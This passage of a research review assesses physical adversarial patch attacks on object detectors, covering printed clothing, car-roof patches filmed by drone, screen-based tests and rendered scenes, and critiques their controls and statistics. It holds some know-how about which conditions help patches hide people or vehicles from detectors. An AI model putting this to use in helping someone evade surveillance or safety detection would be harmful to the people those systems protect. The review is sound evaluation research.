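The type of garment matters too. In one comparison, the ASR on YOLOv2 was 77.1% for the T-shirt, 28.7% for a skirt and 89.3% for a dress, compared with 9.2% for the random control. The T-shirt's score matches its indoor score in a separate table, so this comparison probably used only the indoor videos. If the control was again a T-shirt, it is a poor match for the dress, which shows the camera more of the pattern. A random dress might have hidden people more often than a random T-shirt.

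The ASR of the optimised T-shirt fell from 79.1% at 1.6 m to 25.7% at 7 m, but Hu and colleagues did not report the ASR of the random T-shirt at those distances. If it stayed near 9%, the pattern-specific effect at 7 m would be about 17 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if people in random clothes also became harder to detect at that distance.

The videos also reversed a ranking from the pasted test, because of the choice of views rather than the printing. When software pasted patterns onto people, a single copy of the patch from Thys and colleagues was much stronger than a repeated version. In the videos, the repeated version was stronger overall because part of it faced the camera as the wearer turned.

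### Cars filmed from above

Du and colleagues printed their optimised patches on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth-floor balcony and the drone. They had 4,699 frames of the side street with patches and 526 without, and 1,084 and 1,042 frames of the car park. They could not pair the frames, so they compared averages, using what they call the objectness score ratio (OSR):

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{average objectness of a car with the patch}}{\text{average objectness of the same car without it}}.$$

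If a car's average objectness is 0.9 without a patch and 0.3 with one, the OSR is 0.33. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

The ratio measures the patch's effect accurately only if the two recordings are otherwise alike. Suppose a car without a patch scores 0.9 in the sun and 0.6 in the shade. If it is filmed without the patch only in the sun and with the patch only in the shade, a patch with no effect will have an OSR of 0.67. Du and colleagues recorded whether each car was in sun or shade, but could not cover every combination. In the car park, the blue car was in the shade and the grey and white cars were in the sun, so the much stronger result for the blue car could be due to its colour, the light or both.

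Du and colleagues also measured how often the detector missed a car. Their normalised detection rate is the share of frames that score above a chosen threshold with the patch, divided by the share without it.

The main limitation is that they printed only optimised patches. The OSR compares a patched car with a bare one, so it combines the effect of the pattern with the effect of having any sheet of paper on the roof. Their pasted test, which did include random patterns, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. A pasted random pattern that reduces objectness by 29% leaves 71% of the original score, equivalent to an OSR of about 0.71.

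| Scene and position | OSR on film, optimised print | Equivalent for a pasted random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 0.20 to 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Side street, strips around car | 0.43 (grey car), 0.75 (white car) | 0.78 |
| Car park, roof | 0.21 (blue), 0.51 (grey), 0.75 (white) | 0.49 |

On the side street, the roof patches did so much better than a pasted random pattern that the optimisation very probably helped. The evidence is much weaker for the strips around the white car, whose OSR is close to that of the random equivalent. It is weakest for the grey and white cars in the car park, where the printed optimised patches were no more effective than a pasted random one. A printed random patch might also have been weaker than a pasted one, so these figures do not show that optimisation failed. Filming a printed random patch on each roof would have settled the question.

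The same results appear in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. All 11 OSR values in its table of filmed results match those of Du and colleagues, as do the total numbers of frames (5,225 and 2,126), and the table's caption cites their paper. The two papers therefore report the same filmed experiment, so the later one does not count as a replication. Its conclusion that roof patches work better than strips in the real world rests on only two filmed tests of the strips, one on each of two cars.

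### A failed attack in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patches by hiring a drone pilot to film a Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 m). They fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) wide to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. In 22 videos, they found no frame in which a patch worked.

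Unlike the attack by Du and colleagues, this one was meant to make Faster R-CNN draw many false boxes on the patch and overlook real objects elsewhere in the image. The researchers measured how well it worked by pasting the patch into images and comparing it with a random control. The table gives results for the larger of two patch sizes on two versions of the detector, one trained further on images taken from aircraft and the other on images taken from a low-flying drone.

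| Pasted patch | mAP, aircraft images | Average recall, aircraft images | mAP, drone images | Average recall, drone images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 62% | 71% | 77% |
| Random | 27% | 38% | 71% | 76% |
| Optimised | 0% | 1% | 2% | 73% |

On the drone images, the random patch had almost no effect. The optimised patch removed nearly all of the mAP but only 4 points of recall, because it produced many false boxes but hid few vehicles. On the aircraft images, the random patch alone removed 18 of the 45 points of mAP.

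Hartnett and colleagues did not need to film a random patch as a control, because their attack had no effect to explain. A negative result instead requires evidence that the experiment could have detected a working attack. The team photographed the printed patches up close with mobile phones, and the detector drew many false boxes on the photographs, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. They also pasted a patch into one of the desert images, where it worked.

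The control for the close-ups was a photograph of a white wall, and the detector found no objects in it. This shows that a blank surface does not produce false detections, but because the wall has no pattern, it does not show whether any busy print would have produced them. A photograph of a printed random patch would have been a better control.

Scale is the most likely reason for the failure in the air. One of the patches was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so it corresponded to an object 48 m wide. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Hartnett and colleagues optimised only one of their patches with random changes of scale, and this brought no noticeable improvement.

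Du and colleagues printed roof patches of a similar size, but they set the patch size during optimisation to match the printed sheet, used photographs of the same street and car park, and filmed from 40 and 60 m. The two results are therefore compatible. An attacker who knows the scene, the camera height and the detector can lower a car's score, while a patch designed for other images may do nothing. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks on overhead detectors are not an immediate threat. Their experiment supports this for attackers who cannot prepare for a particular place, but it covered only one attack method, and they judged many results by eye.

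### Cardboard figures and a screen

In 2025, Bagley and colleagues proposed a way to give physical tests some of the precision of pasted ones. It has five steps:

1. Place a life-sized cardboard cut-out of a person in a laboratory with controlled lighting.
2. Fix a flat screen in front of it.
3. Show each pattern on the screen in turn, including two controls: a black screen and random noise.
4. Film the scene, record the highest detection score in each frame and average these scores for each pattern.
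5. Repeat this at distances from 2 to 9 m, from up to 45 degrees to either side and from up to 20 degrees above or below.

The experiment used six cut-outs of well-known people and characters, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito. The pose, clothing, light, and position of the patch stay the same, and only the picture on the screen changes. Adding another control takes seconds, so this is one of the few physical methods in which a researcher could easily test ten random patterns instead of one.

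The controls showed that detection scores generally fell as the camera moved away, even with noise on the screen or no patch at all. The optimised patches also lost much of their effect with distance. Attack scores alone would have hidden this. Suppose, for illustration, that the average score with noise is 0.90 at 2 m and 0.55 at 9 m, while the score with an optimised patch is 0.30 at 2 m and 0.45 at 9 m. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the patch seems to work at both distances. But its advantage over noise shrinks from 0.60 to 0.10, and most of its apparent success at 9 m comes from the distance.

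Bagley and colleagues found that their own patches usually lowered the scores more than the patch from Thys and colleagues did, but the results were erratic, with large spikes at some distances. The patches only roughly followed the pattern the researchers had expected, which was to work best from straight ahead and weaken steadily towards the sides. Such irregular results in a controlled laboratory suggest that a test at one distance and one angle is weak evidence of how well a patch works.

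A screen gives off light, whereas paper only reflects it, so a displayed pattern may look brighter than anything around it in a dim room and washed out in sunlight. Screens can also show more vivid colours than most printers, and their colours may shift when the camera moves to the side. These problems affect every displayed pattern, but not necessarily equally. Fine noise blurs towards grey on either medium, while the bold shapes of an optimised patch may benefit from stronger colours. The patch could therefore outperform the noise by more on a screen than on paper.

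Bagley and colleagues optimised their patches without the penalty on unprintable colours, because a screen does not need it. The original patch from Thys and colleagues was optimised with this penalty, which may put it at a disadvantage on the screen. That disadvantage would not apply to the second version, which Bagley and colleagues made without the penalty.

A flat cardboard figure seen from 45 degrees looks about 30% narrower, while a real person turned by the same angle shows a shoulder and the side of the head. The side views therefore test the detector on a distorted photograph of a person more than on a person standing at an angle.

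Displaying patterns on a screen is a very good way to rank them and measure them against controls, but it cannot show how well a printed patch would work outdoors. A sensible compromise would be to print the best patch and one noise patch and repeat a few of the positions, to see whether the gap between the two patches on the screen also appears on paper.

The published scores from the cut-outs are also limited to YOLOv2, the detector the patches were made for. Bagley and colleagues tried other detectors in physical tests, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". These results would have been valuable, especially alongside the noise control. The same patches had transferred well to the two smallest versions of YOLOv5 in the pasted test, so a reader who saw only the published figures could easily overestimate the threat to an unknown detector.

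### Field tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent field tests vary widely in their controls, and few match the one Zhu and colleagues used, a second thermal coat with randomly placed squares. Cao and colleagues filmed from inside a car as it approached a pedestrian at about 7 km/h, using the same car, phone and pedestrian for the attack and the control. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet of A4 paper, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. When they held the optimised patch on the same size of paper, it missed them for more than two seconds, over the last 4 m before contact. The blank sheet rules out covering as the explanation, but another busy pattern might have had the same effect. The result also rests on only about 60 frames (two seconds at 30 frames per second), all from the same approach.

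Some results are informative even without a random print as a control. In a test on 540 filmed frames in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 m. People normally become harder to detect as they move away, so the rise is good evidence that the patch was losing its effect. The same test shows that defences need controls too, because PAD, a defence that removes suspicious areas from an image, tended to mistake people for patches. PAD could therefore cause a detector to miss a person, and only a test on people without patches would show how often.

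*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success rates for a printed patch 24 cm wide, based on 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m and from straight ahead. Repeating each position is good practice, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Sixteen successes out of 20 would give an ASR of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. To measure precisely how much better the patch works than a random patch of the same size, researchers would need to run at least as many trials with the random patch.

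*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* filmed two actors turning around in printed adversarial clothes. The clothes had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.06% on Faster R-CNN without a defence and more than 64.84% against each of nine defences. In rendered images, average precision (AP) was 88.52% with a random texture and 0.03% with an optimised one, so random clothes are very unlikely to explain the 96.06%. The rendered control is weaker evidence for the defended detectors, because the filmed ASR was lower and a defence might itself react to random clothing.

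A rendered control can also overstate the effect of a random pattern. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, random clothes clearly raised miss rates in renders but hardly raised them when filmed. The optimised clothes, made from printed fabric and aluminium film, had an average attack success rate of 99.6% in renders and 71.0% when filmed. A bold pattern alone is unlikely to account for most of the 71.0%.

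The size of the printed squares also helps explain the weak effect of the random clothes. Each square of the optimised pattern was 25 mm wide. If the random clothes used the same squares, each square would shrink to a single pixel only when a person 1.75 m tall was about 70 pixels high in the image. Blur from distance alone would therefore not have hidden the random pattern in closer views, so the difference between the renders and the film probably has other causes as well.

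## Rendered results checked against matched photographs

The results of a fair comparison inside a renderer may still differ from what a camera would record. Checking this requires photographs of a printed pattern and renders of the same pattern from the same camera positions. PADetBench can't provide matched photographs because its scenes exist only in CARLA. *REAP* used them to compare how real and pasted patches looked, but not whether a detector missed the signs. Yuan and Zhang compared detection outcomes, using a method they call AdvScene.

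### Rebuilding a real scene

AdvScene has five steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions, without a patch.
2. Build a 3D model of it by Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. A program can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.
3. Choose one view, the anchor view, and optimise a flat patch for the object in it.
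4. Attach the patch to the object's surface in the 3D model.
5. Render the clean and patched models from the same camera positions and run a vision model on both.

The fourth step is the hardest, because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. A layer of colour floating in front of a sign could look right in that view but appear to slide off the sign when the camera moves. To prevent this, AdvScene fits a plane to the front of the object, places new blobs on it and limits how far each one can move. When Yuan and Zhang removed these limits, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better, but scene depth in other views became slightly less accurate. A close match in one picture is therefore weak evidence that the patch is in the right place.

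Attaching the patch also changes the rest of the picture a little, so the clean and patched renders are close but not perfectly matched. Outside the patch, they differed by 0.049 on average, about a third of the difference between the clean render and the original photograph (0.137).

### Success rates in photographs and renders

Yuan and Zhang checked the method on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed a patch for each object, attached it and took about 305 photographs per scene. A program estimated the camera position for each photograph and rendered the patched model from that position. They also tested flat overlays, for which a program reshaped the patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a render of the unpatched model.

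An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the object the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
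| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All views | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The flat overlays were 60 points too high in close views from the side and 11 to 16 points too low in several other groups. These errors partly cancel, so the average over all views was only 6 points too high. If each of the eight groups counts equally, the typical error is 19 points for the overlays and 6 for AdvScene.

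AdvScene's total differed from the photographs by less than 1 point, but here too errors in opposite directions cancelled out. At distances up to 3 m, every group was within about 5 points of the photographs, some too high and some too low. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene was too high by 17 points nearly head-on and by 15 points at moderate angles. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the 3D model or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. A test with more distant views would have had a larger total error.

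They attribute the overlays' failure at close range to the shape of the patch. A real patch seen from 75 degrees to the side appears about a quarter of its full width, while an overlay can keep too much of its front-facing appearance. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 1 to 3 m the real patches worked more often from the side than from the front, and the overlay results were 11 points too low.

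The objects may differ between the groups, with more books and laptops in the close views and more road signs farther away. The group of close side views must contain at least 500 photographs, because one success in a smaller group would give a rate above 0.19%, but those photographs could come from only two of the seven objects. Results for each object would show whether the 60-point error is typical of flat overlays.

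Yuan and Zhang summarize the agreement with a measure they call consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \left|\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{photographed}}\right|.$$

This gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlays. The measure compares success rates rather than individual pairs of images, and it equals the highest share of pairs that could have had the same result. From the totals alone, the true share of matching results for AdvScene could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The lowest values are impossible because, in the close group from the side, the attack almost always failed in both the photographs and the renders. Yuan and Zhang have the matched pairs, so they could count how many photographs had the same result as their renders.

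### Attack gain and the missing random patch

AdvScene's larger tests use only renders. The vision model would fail on some of them even without a patch, so Yuan and Zhang report the attack gain, which subtracts those failures from the attack success rate (ASR). The subtraction also removes failures caused by a badly reconstructed scene, provided that the flaws affect the renders with and without the patch equally.

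Attack gain still includes the effect of covering part of the object. Yuan and Zhang did not test a random patch, although they could have attached one to the 3D models without taking more photographs.

The omission can matter a lot for detectors. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) rendered vehicles from above, once with an optimised decal on the roof and once with an ordinary design of the same size. They counted only vehicles the model had detected in the clean render, so the failure rate without a decal is zero and the attack gain equals the ASR.

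| Model | ASR, optimised decal | ASR, ordinary design | Pattern-specific effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |

On the two detectors, most of the attack gain came from having a decal on the roof, whatever its pattern. On DeepLabv3, a segmentation model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, most of the gain came from the optimised pattern. The attack gain alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

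One of Yuan and Zhang's experiments did include something close to a busy control pattern. They put patches optimised in one scene on the same kind of object in other scenes. The success rate fell almost to the level without a patch, so a bold pattern alone does not explain why patches worked in their own scenes. However, success again meant producing one particular wrong label, which covering an object would rarely do. Covering an object may be enough to make a detector miss it, which is an easier goal.

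### What the check means for road signs

The photographic check has the same limitation. It used a Vision Transformer classifier, while the road-scene tests used two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. A small rendering error could leave a classifier's label unchanged but push a detector's confidence in a box below the threshold, so accuracy on one task does not guarantee accuracy on the other.

The road scenes come from 28 driving recordings in the Waymo dataset. Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each scene by changing one of nine camera settings at a time, such as direction, distance or zoom. As the camera moved, the attack gain fell faster in these scenes than in a second set of 59 scenes, each centred on one object. It also fell unevenly, because moving the camera one way, but not the other, could leave a roadside sign facing away from it. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR lost detections in different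 views.

These results are reasonable evidence that an attack's success in one view is a poor guide to its success over the rest of a drive. They are much weaker evidence of how often a detector would miss a real sign, because nobody printed these patches and photographed them on the signs. The distances are also a problem because AdvScene was most accurate within 3 m, and a car rarely gets that close to a road sign. Yuan and Zhang limit their main conclusions to near and medium distances, but in the rendered tests they measure distance relative to the anchor view, so a "near" view could be much more than 3 m from the sign.

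The sign's size in pixels probably matters more than its distance in metres, since a higher-resolution camera can capture a distant sign in as much detail as a lower-resolution camera captures a close one. Reporting the results of the photographic check by sign size in pixels would make them easier to apply to other cameras.

A better check for detectors would use photographs and renders of both an optimised patch and a random one on the same sign. If the renderer overstates the success of both patches by 17 points, the difference between them is still correct, and the renders are more useful than their raw success rates suggest. If it overstates only the optimised patch's success, the pattern-specific effect is 17 points too large. The existing check can't distinguish these cases because each scene had only one patch.

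### Reproducing real light and colour

AdvScene changes the camera's position but not the lighting. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2024) had earlier changed both in a room and tried to reproduce the effects digitally. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, and controlled the light with a coloured lamp. One patch, optimised for YOLOv3, lay beside the objects and was meant to suppress every detection. Another, optimised for YOLOv5, covered part of a single object. Both detectors are now old, but the comparison remains useful because the objects stayed in place while one condition changed at a time.

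The geometry was fairly easy to reproduce digitally. In both the photographs and the digital versions, the first patch still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees but stopped working when rotated by more than 20 degrees within the picture. The digital patch was stronger throughout.

The light was much harder to imitate digitally. In one comparison under coloured light, mAP was 0.40 in the photograph and 0.14 in the digital version, a mismatch that Schack and colleagues put at about 64%. The digital test therefore greatly overstated the patch's effect. They had trained a small neural network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best imitated the lamp, but they had only 28 images, including one for testing, so a better method might have produced a closer match.

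The mismatch also depended on the colour. In the room, the patch stopped working under light with a hue between about 200 and 300 degrees, roughly blue to purple. The digital version showed only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. Changing the hue digitally also made YOLOv3's results fluctuate, while real coloured light did not, so part of the error came from the software recolouring the whole scene.

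Brightness also caused a large difference between the real and digital patches. Schack and colleagues locked the camera's exposure, so strong light overexposed the picture and washed out the real patch. This returned mAP to its level without a patch, while the digital patch worked at every brightness.

No single correction for brightness would fix this for the YOLOv5 patch, because the detector's confidence changed in opposite directions for different objects. As the light rose from 6 to 61 lux, its confidence in the patched person fell from 0.54 to 0.01, while its confidence in the patched tennis racket rose from 0 to 0.71. Confidence without a patch was measured only in normal light, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the patch.

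They used a patch of random noise to test whether larger patches hid too much of the object. They accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the optimised patch, and so excluded the largest patch on the bottle and the plant. This is a sensible precaution, but they could not have applied the rule to every result. Confidence for the person was 0.68 with the smallest patch, so it would have had to be at least 0.98 with the noise, far above the 0.70 measured without any patch. Publishing the noise scores would have been more informative than using them only to exclude results.

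### Later tests with printed patches

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) compared the same patches in digital images and as printed stickers on five objects, half a metre from the camera.

| Detector | Confidence without a patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
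| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing the patch removed roughly four-fifths of the effect on YOLOv3 and three-quarters on Faster R-CNN. Almost all of the remaining effect on YOLOv3 came from one cup, for which detection confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.58. Confidence for the potted plant was higher with the printed patch than without it. Biton and colleagues did not print a random patch, so it is unclear whether the patch's pattern mattered for the cup.

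They also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds in a laboratory with constant conditions. On average, 78% of the pixels changed between consecutive photographs. Counting changed pixels is therefore a poor way to judge a renderer, since two real photographs of the same scene would also fail. Comparing the detector's output on renders and photographs avoids this problem, especially if the researcher also reports how much the output varies between repeated photographs.

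Shrestha and colleagues tried to check their rendered decals with photographs of two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance appears the same size in the image as a real vehicle seen from the air. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the printed decal. Of these, 21 pairs matched the range of heights in the renders, and the attack failed in all 21.

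No successes in 21 independent trials would put the true success rate below 13.3%, with 95% confidence:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133.$$

The rendered test gave a rate of 12.1% for views from almost directly above, so Shrestha and colleagues rightly conclude that the photographs neither confirm nor contradict it. However, the limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pairs from the same position always had the same result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the limit would rise to 35%.

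The only success came from a pair they had excluded because it corresponded to a lower height than any in the renders. This fits their rendered results, in which the decal worked best at low heights, but it is a single case. They also did not photograph the ordinary design. They would need roughly 2,000 independent photographs of each decal to have a good chance of detecting the 1.7-point difference they found on RetinaNet.

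An inaccurate digital test could still be useful if it ranked patterns correctly, but it may not. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the strips around a car lowered objectness more than the roof patch did in the digital test, but less in the outdoor recordings. The paper suggests that small errors in placing the strips and changes in the camera's view weakened them outdoors, while the roof patch moved with the car. Differences in light or angle between the unmatched recordings could also have contributed.
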